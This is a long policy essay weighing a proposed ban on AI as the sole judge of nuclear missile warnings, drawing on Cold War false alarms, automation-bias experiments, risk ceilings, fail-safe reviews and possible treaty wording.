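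Ford, a former senior State Department official for arms control, makes a related argument about choosing a response. He thinks critics should compare AI with what a president can do in a few minutes, rather than with an ideal of unhurried deliberation with expert staff. As he understands it, a president under attack chooses from a limited menu of prepared strike options. AI might quickly adapt an option to spare certain targets and estimate how many civilians the strike would kill, leaving more room for moral judgment. Ford acknowledges that overwhelmed operators can cede their judgment to a computer. But his proposal concerns what happens after a warning has been assessed, so a ban on AI as the sole judge of the warning would not affect it.

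His test is also a fair one for assessment, where it means comparing the minutes a leader has now with the minutes a leader would have with AI. The most direct challenge to the idea that AI would add minutes comes from Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. They argue that time saved in processing may never reach the decision-maker, because people would have to use it to check the output. Even if a system is highly accurate on average, today's warning could be one of its rare mistakes, so someone has to probe each one. Staff would also have to look for errors that machine vision can make but no human observer would. Finally, people may need to understand the reasons for a warning to judge whether it is true, which takes longer when the system is opaque.

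Suppose analysts need four minutes to assess a warning unaided, and software can do it in one. The software saves three minutes if nobody checks its result. A two-minute check reduces the saving to one minute, and a four-minute check makes the process a minute slower than unaided analysis. The saving is greatest when the machine is the sole classifier, which the ban would forbid. Amoroso and colleagues give a legal reason for taking the time to check. International law permits force in self-defence only when it is necessary and proportionate, and a state that acts on a false warning may be responding to an attack that isn't happening.

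They do not measure how long the checks would take, and claim only that these "may offset and even reduce" the time available. Good design could shorten them. An officer might start checking the radar data while the software was still refining its tracks, or need only a few seconds to see that two sensors disagreed. The case for AI assistance still holds if such checks are quick. Sankaran, however, doubts that there is much time to gain. Satellites already pick up a launch within seconds, and he expects that AI might speed up the existing system only incrementally. Software also can't enable a radar to detect a missile that is still below its horizon. If he is right, the larger savings would have to come from human steps such as assessment and the conference calls.

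Scharre raised a different problem, which is that a leader who receives an earlier warning but doesn't know whether to trust the algorithm behind it may spend the extra minutes confused.

### A rule that outlives its reasons

Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, would choose a self-driving Waymo over an average human driver every time. He expects that within five or ten years AI will be better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old" at much of the work of collecting and interpreting intelligence. If he is right, a rule written for today's models would force warning centres to rely on the weaker judge. McGuire is also reluctant to add restrictions, because he thinks AI must be "throughout our NC3 complex" and will hugely benefit early warning. He looked in government for decisions besides the use of nuclear weapons that should be reserved for humans, and found no clear ones.

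This objection is stronger against the narrow ban than the others are, because it concerns the human assessor. As the machine improves, the assessor catches fewer errors, and the delays and mistaken vetoes matter more. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Singer's argument. A permanent ban does no harm if no state will ever want to hand over assessment, but it isn't redundant if states will want to because the machines are better. An opponent can use either argument, but not both about the same period.

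Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the National Security Council staff, replied to Schneider that using nuclear weapons is inherently a political decision. That is a good reason to keep the launch decision with a president, but it applies less to classification, because whether an object is a warhead is a question of fact. Politics does matter when the missile is real and the question is whether someone launched it on purpose.

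A better reply is that nobody would know when the machine had become better than people at judging warnings. Scharre noted that self-driving cars improved by driving on real roads and had accidents along the way. A warning system cannot learn from real nuclear attacks, and nobody could tolerate the accidents. Years of quiet operation might prove that it raised few false alarms, but not that it would recognize an attack or count the warheads correctly. Scharre's broader claim, made in January 2025, that AI cannot adapt to new situations may become outdated, but the shortage of real cases is a more lasting problem. But he also said that AI whose workings people could truly understand would be a "gamechanger".

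Governments could also require themselves to review the rule at intervals, or allow it to be lifted once systems met an agreed standard. Dumbacher's restriction has a condition of this kind. Such a condition would weaken the objection, but it would also give up some of the permanence that Kimball wants from legislation. In the meantime, the better machine would still be useful, since the assessor could see its output and would usually have good reason to agree.

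### Lin's weighing of costs and benefits

Lin thinks the published debate is too negative about AI in nuclear forces and covers only a small part of the subject. AI might be useful for predicting when missile parts will fail, screening personnel, or combining data from sensors that could signal an airborne attack. He also wants policymakers to consider the weapons along with the software. For example, a country that gave up its silo-based missiles would have less to fear from a false warning because it would not need to launch quickly.

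Instead of a general ban, Lin offers six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The conditions can't be measured on a common scale, so he advises officials to count how many are present. He doesn't apply the list to early warning, but applying it roughly separates the same two roles as the prohibition would.

| Lin's condition | AI as sole classifier | AI assisting a human assessor |
|---|---|---|
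| Mistakes have minor consequences | No | No, though a person may catch some |
| Similar commercial uses exist | Hardly, for judging an attack | Partly, for tracking and sensor fusion |
| People have time to review the output | No review takes place | A few minutes at most |
| Clear facts exist to test it against | For false alarms, but not for attacks | Better for tracking, because test launches have known paths |
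| The rest of the system works without it | No | Yes, if staff can still use the original data |
| Something can limit the damage if it fails | Only if leaders wait for other evidence | The assessor, and leaders who wait |

Lin favours judging each use separately, with humans keeping meaningful control. His conditions favour having AI assist people over letting it classify a warning alone, but he would leave states to restrain themselves and doesn't expect them to reach acceptable agreements. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't observe AI development because it happens indoors. Even an inspector in the room would need to see the code a computer was actually running to know what it was doing, and a determined state could disguise that code. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

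The difficulty of verifying compliance is an objection to a treaty, but a government could still adopt the prohibition for its own forces. It would benefit whether or not its rivals did the same, because acting on its own false alarm could bring a nuclear reply. It would still be exposed to its rivals' false alarms, and it could not reliably find out whether a person was checking them.

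## The case that requiring a human assessor is not enough

Some experts share the worry about AI judging a warning alone, but think that requiring a human assessor would leave most of the danger in place. AI used elsewhere may already have shaped what the assessor believes, and the assessor may miss the machine's error anyway. Both problems would matter less if a president did not have to decide before the missiles landed. Most of these experts want other measures in addition to human control, although a numerical limit on risk or an end to launch on warning could in principle replace it.

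### AI outside the warning centre

Shanahan writes that the U.S. Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many more networks, sensors and platforms outside NC3 feed into them or could. He names the computer-vision models of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that began in 2017, and language models that staff use to define a problem or analyse a mission. None of these systems classifies a missile attack, but each could contribute to a report that another country is preparing for war, and an officer who has read that report will interpret a missile track differently.

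Supporters of the prohibition trust people partly because people know things the warning system doesn't, such as the political context. If AI helped produce that knowledge, the human judgment is less independent than it looks, which weakens an important part of the case for the prohibition.

Suppose certain sensor readings are 1,000 times as likely during an attack as on an ordinary day. An officer who thought the chance of an attack that day was one in a million should raise it to about 1 in 1,000, and would probably report a false alarm. If intelligence reports had already persuaded the officer that the chance was 1 in 1,000, the same readings would raise it to about 1 in 2. A faulty AI model in an intelligence agency could therefore make a false alarm look like a real attack, even if the warning centre used no AI.

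Nobody has published evidence of how often AI has this effect, but the tools are in use. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarizes a workshop of 30 specialists, the American military has used narrow AI for years to process signals intelligence and early-warning data. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes software from Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. About 25,000 of the software's roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023 were accurate, or 78 percent, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were false signs of an attack. Such software might also calm a crisis. Company officials say it identified activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear escalation.

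Shanahan expects that once militaries connect several AI models, a small error in one could have disproportionate effects further along, and that automation bias would make people less likely to notice the error. An adversary might also cause such errors deliberately, for example with a fabricated video of a leader or disinformation tailored to the signs of war that analysts watch for.

As a first step, Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and he wants studies that map AI's possible influences from the most likely to the most dangerous. Disclosure would help an assessor decide how much weight to give a report, but it would be hard to keep complete because generative AI's output may enter nuclear planning through broader assessments that don't mention it.

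All of this would add to a prohibition. Shanahan calls the existing consensus on human control "only opening moves", and Paul Scharre and Michael Depp likewise call the American-Chinese statement "a valuable first step" in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. A supporter of the prohibition can accept Shanahan's whole argument and reply that his studies would never be finished, since he expects them to need continual refinement, and that a rule for a few warning centres could take effect in the meantime. The rule would also give some protection against the influence he describes, because an intelligence report can change what an officer expects but not what a radar detects.

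### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan suggest a ceiling on the risk of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year. States would set it by first agreeing on the general goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then turning that goal into a number.

Choosing the ceiling is a political judgment about how much risk is tolerable. If nine nuclear-armed states each stayed just below the suggested ceiling, the chance of at least one accidental launch in a century would be about 1 in 11,000. With a ceiling of 1 in a million, it would be about 1 in 1,100. Each state would then divide its allowed risk among the ways an accident could start. Under the suggested ceiling, if a false picture of an attack appeared once in ten years and nothing else could cause an accident, the later safeguards together could fail no more than once in a million such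 cases.

No one can confirm from experience that a state meets such a ceiling. By a standard statistical rule, if an event has not happened in N years, its yearly probability is below about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. The United States has had missile-warning radars for some 65 years without an accidental launch, which rules out only yearly risks above about 1 in 20. It would take 30 million years without a launch to confirm a yearly risk below 1 in 10 million this way.

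Engineers would therefore have to estimate the probability of each failure and multiply these probabilities along the event tree. They can count how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, but they have much less failure data for a warning system. To show that a check misses no more than one false warning in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a miss, and the trials would be only as realistic as the attacks and stress they simulated. A new version of the model might need new trials.

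Multiplying failure rates also gives the wrong answer when safeguards can fail from the same cause. Suppose two checks each miss one false alarm in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same alarm one time in a million. If 1% of the first check's failures have a cause that also defeats the second, such as the same flawed training data, both miss it about once in 100,000 times, or ten times as often. An officer who sees only the software's output can fail along with the software in this way. Shanahan also doubts that any current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. If he is right, no state could calculate its total risk with much confidence.

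Taken literally, the ceiling would replace the prohibition, since it would allow a fully automatic classifier in any system whose total risk was low enough. Saltini and Pan don't go that far. They ask the United States and China to build on their commitment to human control, and they note that reactor regulators kept layers of redundant safeguards and some fixed requirements after beginning to calculate risks.

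Supporters of a simple rule can point out that the first American study to quantify the risk of reactor accidents dates from 1975, but regulators didn't issue their policy statement on using such methods until 1995. Nuclear-armed states would have far less data to work with, and they keep their systems secret from each other. Agreeing on a simple rule may not be quick either. According to Shanahan, an early draft of the American-led declaration on military AI asked governments to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing" nuclear decisions, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

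Saltini and Pan answer that a rule requiring human presence would be very hard to verify. They add that even a failed attempt to calculate the risk would be worthwhile, because it would show how little such commitments guarantee. Calculating the risk is probably more useful for comparing safeguards than for proving that a state has kept its risk below a set limit. A government that cannot tell whether its yearly risk is 1 in a thousand or 1 in a million might still learn that an independent radar check reduces it more than a second look at the same screen.

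### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive study of how a country's own nuclear weapons might go off or be launched by accident, by mistake or without authority. The idea gained political backing when Senator Sam Nunn told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that he would ask Defense Secretary Dick Cheney for a sweeping review of American safeguards. He hoped President Bush would challenge the Soviets to do the same.

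Cheney set up a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador. The committee had to judge whether the command system could prevent unauthorized use and still carry out an authorized order reliably and on time, according to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which now promotes such reviews. Study groups examined nuclear policy, the weapons, the command system, coded locks, and devices for destroying a missile after launch. The committee also considered how a war might start through misinterpretation or miscalculation. It heard from experts outside government, had teams challenge its findings, and took account of dissent. Much of its report remains classified. The clearest known result is that the Navy put coded control devices on its ballistic missile submarines, apparently by 1996 or 1997.

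Congress ordered a second review in December 2021, and it ended in 2024, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. This one directly covered attack assessment. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* gives the review's scope as nuclear weapons, NC3 and "integrated tactical warning/attack assessment systems". One of the review's aims was to prevent mistaken use of nuclear weapons after a false warning. NTI reports elsewhere that Congress has received a briefing, but outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers concluded about AI.

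Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI, wants a new generation of fail-safe reviews that account for AI. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), she calls questions of human control "insufficient", because leaders may rely on AI-generated assessments or have so little time that they must depend on AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that tests can validate a technology. She thinks all three assumptions may now be wrong. Reviewers of an attack warning system who dropped these assumptions would have to trace which models contribute to the assessment and check whether officers can still reach the original sensor data. They could also feed the system a false attack to see who notices.

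A fail-safe review would add to the ban on AI as sole judge, and might well recommend it. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists the two-person rule, under which nobody can launch or detonate a nuclear weapon alone, among existing fail-safe measures. A requirement for a human assessor would likewise specify who must take part, and officers could follow it without anyone calculating a probability.

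The argument that a simple rule can be agreed sooner is weaker against reviews, because a government can order a review without consulting any other state. Reviews are still slow, however. The second American review took two to three years, and the Navy needed at least four years after the first review to finish installing its coded devices. In the meantime, a defense secretary could order that software alone may not classify an attack.

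A published rule might also reassure other countries in a way that secret findings cannot. Berghofer (2025) argues in *Guarding the unthinkable* that governments could say more about their safeguards without giving away secrets. She cites France, whose defence code sets out its system of government control over nuclear weapons. But the United States is the only country known to have comprehensively reviewed its safeguards, and it has done so only twice.

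### Giving up launch on warning

The most thorough remedy would be to remove the deadline by having the president always wait for nuclear detonations before retaliating. It would then make little difference whether a person or a machine had raised a false alarm.

A policy of waiting could greatly reduce the risk of accidental launch. In the earlier example, a country has a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and its leader acts on 1 in 10 of the false warnings that get through. If the policy reduced that share to 1 in 1,000, the yearly risk would fall to 1 in 10 million, the ceiling Saltini and Pan suggest, without any improvement in the software or the officers.

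Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop observed that there are many ways to give leaders more time to decide, some of which may be less risky than AI. They also feared that AI analysis could shorten that time by encouraging leaders to decide faster. The Federation recommends comparing AI with changes in doctrine and simpler upgrades before adopting it. This is sensible because the deadline itself is one of the main reasons for wanting faster assessment.

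However, a state can tolerate waiting until after an attack to retaliate only if its weapons and leaders could survive the first strike. States usually rely on submarines to ensure that some weapons survive. Shanahan warns that AI might one day help adversaries reliably locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would weaken confidence in retaliation and increase the incentive to strike first. A state that had given up launch on warning might therefore return to it because of AI that has no role in warning.

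Waiting also does little to prevent mistakes that build up slowly. Shanahan points out that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises. Misleading intelligence could persuade them over that time to strike first. A false warning could still send command aircraft into the air, which an adversary might take as preparation for an attack.

There are also political obstacles. The American defence bill for fiscal 2022 barred the Pentagon from reducing the alert level of its intercontinental missiles or cutting their number below 400, according to The Cipher Brief. A president could probably still decide to wait for detonations before launching, since that would not change the missiles' alert level. But other states could not verify that decision, and the president could reverse it during a crisis.

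The prohibition would be much less urgent for a state that kept to such a policy. Supporters of the prohibition can reply that few governments are likely to change their launch posture soon, whereas a rule on classification would leave war plans and alert levels as they are. The two measures would also work well together, because an officer with only four minutes may have to accept the software's count. Several hours would allow time to go back to the original data, ask the radar sites to check their equipment, and see whether the predicted impacts occur.

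## Whether human assessors catch machine errors

The case for the prohibition assumes that people who judge a warning independently will notice when the machine is wrong. The best support for this comes from the Cold War, when officers on duty disbelieved false reports of attack from American and Soviet systems. Accidents with conventional weapons are less encouraging, and experiments on how people use machine advice have had mixed results.

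### False attacks on American screens

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet strike. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated a Soviet attack, then in use for testing NORAD's computers, somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the fault. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion.

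The size of the attack on the display did not reveal that it was false. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says the display had all the marks of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. A National Security Archive headline gives the number of attacking missiles as 1,400. In a memo filed with Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that the display included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and began the procedures for a mass raid.

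Officers caught the error because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers, noticed the mismatch in less than a minute. NORAD's own staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. According to Brown, it took less than six minutes to establish that the attack was spurious. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. The Archive's headline also gives eight, but states that NORAD concluded an attack was under way, which contradicts both other accounts. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

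Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reportedly came close to passing on the false alarm. According to Robert Gates, later defense secretary, an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. However, PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so Gates may have attached the story to the wrong incident. If the story is roughly true, it is a reason to place the human check with warning staff rather than leaders, because the officers could compare the reported number of missiles with the sensor data, while Brzezinski had only the number.

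A faulty chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message formatted as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, to show that the line was working. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, according to a Senate inquiry, Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

On 3 June SAC's display showed 2 missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020. The Pentagon's display showed nothing for the first twelve minutes and then 200. Soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles appeared, all supposedly already landed. These figures come from another of Brown's memos to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Three days later the fault recurred, and SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles while the Pentagon's showed 6.

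Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the displays did not follow the sequence a real launch would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The reported raid size was therefore a clue, but mainly because it kept changing and differed between screens. Even so, the threat assessment conference on 3 June did not end until 32 minutes after the first false reading. The Pentagon's duty officer had called it partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack.

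Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machine, and that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. But GAO, which audits the government for Congress, stated in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Bomber crews had started their engines on both days in June. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of an attack, so he acted before anyone had assessed the data.

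These alarms are good evidence that people can catch errors in equipment that processes or relays sensor data. The sensors were right each time, so officers could discover the error by checking them. An AI classifier might instead misinterpret something the sensors had actually detected, and checking them would then only confirm that something was there.

### Errors that begin with the sensors

A sensor error of this kind occurred a month before the November alarm, when the radar in Oregon misidentified a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in a White House memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that one of three West Coast radars had reported the launch "with high confidence" and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom thought the rules called for a higher-level conference that would have included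 Brzezinski and Brown, and the duty officers considered calling one. They may have stayed calm partly because a single missile headed for open water was an unlikely way to start a war.

The Soviet alarm of September 1983 was also a sensor error. The satellites mistook sunlight passing through clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to assess the alarm. He thought five missiles were too few for an attack and, according to Messmer, knew that the warning system was new and relatively untested. These reasons came from his judgment of how Americans would start a war and how far to trust the equipment, not from a second sensor. An officer could still make both judgments if AI had interpreted all the data.

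Staff can't count on a false alarm showing only a few missiles or coming from a new system. The false alarm of November 1979 showed hundreds of missiles, and staff would not distrust an AI system for being new after it had been accurate for years.

American officers were also used to dismissing false indications. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors between January 1979 and June 1980. Staff held another 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, or about one every four days. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the missile attack conference that would have brought in the president. AI that filtered out most of the harmless detections would make the staff's work easier, but it would also give them much less practice at dismissing false indications.

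Since no attack took place, the record shows how officers treated false alarms but not whether they would have believed a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of erroneous data, given the "air of confusion" after the staff had identified the error. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real warning. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, worries about the opposite mistake of acting on a false alarm. He argues that officials might have been jumpier, and might have launched bombers or worse, if the same alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

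### When operators trust the machine, and when they don't

The Patriot air-defence system is the usual example of people failing to correct a machine. In 2003, Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. An automated decision aid made the initial error, which was more easily left uncorrected because established practice favoured the automated settings. Human operators were in the loop, as Messmer points out, so a rule that merely required their presence would not have prevented the accidents.

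People can also go wrong by distrusting a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favor of their own mistaken judgment. On this account, the airliner would have been safer if the machine had been the sole classifier. Opponents of the prohibition can fairly cite the case, because a human assessor might also reject a machine's correct finding of "no attack" and raise a false alarm.

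Neither case closely resembles a warning centre. A Patriot crew or a ship's crew may itself be the target, whereas NORAD's officers compared data from several sources with colleagues at other command posts. But the accidents show that a trained operator with the authority to overrule a machine may not use that authority, or may use it badly.

### Experiments with machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used AI advice. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on its wings and tail. They had 10 or 7 seconds per round, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation was correct or incorrect at random.

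Horowitz and Kahn looked for automation bias, in which people rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and for its opposite, algorithm aversion. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more background were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most background. If warning officers are similar, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it more than no training would.

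In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often. This holds for both sets of figures in the paper, which gives the rates as 14 percent of rounds for cadets and 23 percent for the comparison group in one place, and as 6.5 and 11.6 percent in another, without explaining the difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be one reason.

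The cadets' low rate of switching is encouraging for supporters of human assessment, but it does not by itself show good judgment. Someone who ignored all advice would never switch, even when the advice was correct. The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, while the civilians identified 52 percent, hardly better than chance. People who can do a job themselves have less reason to accept help. Warning officers are also expert at reading sensor data, though not data from a real attack.

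The cadets switched more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see the greater confidence in the tested adviser as justified, and outside a laboratory it would be sensible to give a well-tested system more weight. In the experiment, however, the description did not indicate whether the advice was correct. Any AI that a military installed in a warning centre would come with assurances of extensive testing, so officers would have been told to trust it even though it would occasionally be wrong.

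A very reliable machine may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A warning system that had been right every day for ten years would be the kind of aid people stop checking.

Participants in the aircraft task gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation, which probably made bad advice easier to resist. At a warning centre, the officer may well see the software's classification before forming a view. Amoroso and colleagues describe two mental shortcuts that would then favour the machine's answer. People tend to treat the information in front of them as all there is, and their later judgments stay close to the first figure or conclusion they saw.

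*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) examined how people respond to nuclear threats that an automated system would carry out. British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO not to intervene. The experiments provided some, though inconsistent, evidence that automation makes a nuclear threat more credible or effective. Members of the public, but not the MPs, thought an automated threat was more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use than one without automation. Nobody in the study had to judge a warning, so the results don't show whether human assessors catch machine errors. They do suggest that a government might see an advantage in advertising that it had taken people out of the process.

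### What a deferential assessor is worth

An example with invented figures can show how much depends on the assessor's willingness to doubt an alarm. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and the warning system detects 99.9 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over 10 million days, the system would detect 99.9 of about 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 9 percent of its alarms (99.9 out of 1,099.9) would be real.

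In this example, a careful assessor rejects 90 percent of the false alarms and 1 percent of the real ones, while a deferential assessor rejects only 20 percent of the false alarms and none of the real ones.

| Over 10 million days (invented figures) | Real attacks reported to leaders | False alarms reported to leaders | Chance that a reported attack is real | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
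| No assessor | 99.9 | 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| Careful assessor | 98.9 | 100 | 50% | 1.1% |
| Deferential assessor | 99.9 | 800 | 11% | 0.1% |

The careful assessor keeps 900 false alarms from reaching leaders but also stops about one real warning. As a result, missed attacks rise from 1 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000.

The deferential assessor hardly changes the odds that a warning is false, which are still eight to one after this officer confirms an attack. The confirmation could even make matters worse, because a president who hears that a trained officer has reviewed the warning may trust it more than a computer's output alone.

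In both cases, the assessor reviews only alarms and so never sees an attack that the system failed to detect. People can also over-rely on automation by assuming that nothing is wrong because no alert has sounded.

If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per day and everything else stayed the same, an alarm would be real about 91 percent of the time even without an assessor. The careful assessor would then stop about nine false alarms for every real warning wrongly rejected, instead of 900. That would still be useful, but each mistaken rejection would matter more, and officers who knew that war was likely might become less careful. The example also assumes a low rate of false alarms, on 1 day in 10,000, or one every 27 years. The American system put false attacks on its screens four times in the seven months from November 1979, including one on 28 May 1980 that lasted six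 seconds.

### What the check depends on

Nobody knows whether a real assessor would be closer to the careful officer or the deferential one, but the false alarms and experiments suggest that the most important factor is access to data the machine has not already interpreted. In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare NORAD's output with readings straight from the sensors. After the June 1980 alarms, the military made more use of these readings. According to a Pentagon talking paper, Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would now wait to ready its crews until either NORAD had expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or direct sensor data had arrived.

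Direct data would be less useful if the same AI had processed it, because both screens could then show the same error. Officers also need to know what other command posts are seeing. In June 1980 the false figures never appeared on NORAD's own display, and its staff could not tell what their computer was sending to the other posts. Afterwards NORAD installed a screen that showed the outgoing messages, and the command posts kept special voice lines open to identify false displays quickly.

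The assessor also needs enough time to make the comparison. Officers in 1979 noticed the first discrepancies within a minute but took six to eight minutes to resolve them, even though the sensors showed nothing. Working out whether a real object is a warhead or debris could take longer.

Claims about rushed reviews are hard to verify. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target the Lavender system proposed in Gaza, and that one source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp". Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an assessor with plenty of time could still approve bad recommendations because superiors had set a low standard.

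Officers must be able to doubt the machine without ruining their careers. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol, even though he was right. Amoroso and colleagues write that an operator who overrides the system takes the blame if the override proves wrong, while one who goes along with a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Even a well-trained officer therefore has a personal incentive to defer.

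Whether an officer catches a machine error also depends on the organization around the officer. SAC had to get its bombers off the ground before missiles arrived, so it had reason to act on a warning first and question it later. NORAD's task was to determine whether the warning was true. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country is under attack separate from the job of responding. They noted that little or no formal study had been done on the question, but none of the officials they asked disagreed with the recommendation.

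## How the prohibition could be worded

Officers are more likely to catch a machine's error if they have separate sensor readings, time to compare them and the freedom to disagree. A prohibition will secure these conditions only if its text requires them. None of the published proposals includes a clause that a legislature or defence ministry could adopt as it stands. The three illustrative clauses below, which no government has proposed, show how much a few words can change what a prohibition requires.

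The prohibition could be worded as three clauses: (A) Automated output must not be the sole basis of an attack assessment. (B) A named officer on duty must make every attack assessment, including its statement of the attack's size. (C) The officer who makes an attack assessment must have sensor data that did not pass through the model whose output the officer is judging.

Clause A limits the evidence, while Clause B assigns a task to an officer. A warning centre could satisfy Clause A by adding a radar crew's report to the machine's output, even if no one person was responsible for the conclusion. An officer could satisfy Clause B by reading the machine's figure aloud. Clause C depends on Clause B, because there must be an officer to receive the data.

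### The words that decide the effect

The choice between "AI" and "automated" determines which software the rule covers. Saltini counts fixed-rule programs as a kind of AI that nuclear command systems have contained since the Cold War. She wants to distinguish them firmly from deep learning, the layered networks behind current chatbots, because the risks differ. In everyday use "AI" often means only the newer kind, so a contractor could try to escape a ban on AI by describing a classifier as conventional software. American screens showed false attacks in 1979 and 1980 without any machine learning, which is a good reason to cover older programs too.

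The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) avoids this dispute because it defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, whatever software it uses. "Automated" in Clause A also applies whatever the software. The word covers almost everything between a satellite's detector and an analyst's screen, since computers calculate even the tracks that analysts study. This breadth is tolerable because the clause only stops automated output from being the sole basis, whereas barring such output altogether would make the warning centre unable to operate.

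The word "sole" makes the prohibition easy to evade, because any second input lets a lawyer argue that the AI's output was not the only basis for the decision. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security already has a rule of this kind, which forbids staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of benefits, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The rule's latest revision clarifies that using AI for support functions such as translation does not count as sole reliance. A warning centre could also describe sensor fusion as a support function, even though it largely determines what the officer sees.

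The same policy requires human oversight for "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects. Replacing "sole" with "principal" in Clause A would make it cover cases where an officer merely agrees with the machine, but also almost every assessment of a large raid, because nobody can count several hundred missiles by hand. It would be better to define a second basis as evidence that could have contradicted the automated output, such as a reading from a separately processed radar. An officer's signature under the machine's figure would not qualify.

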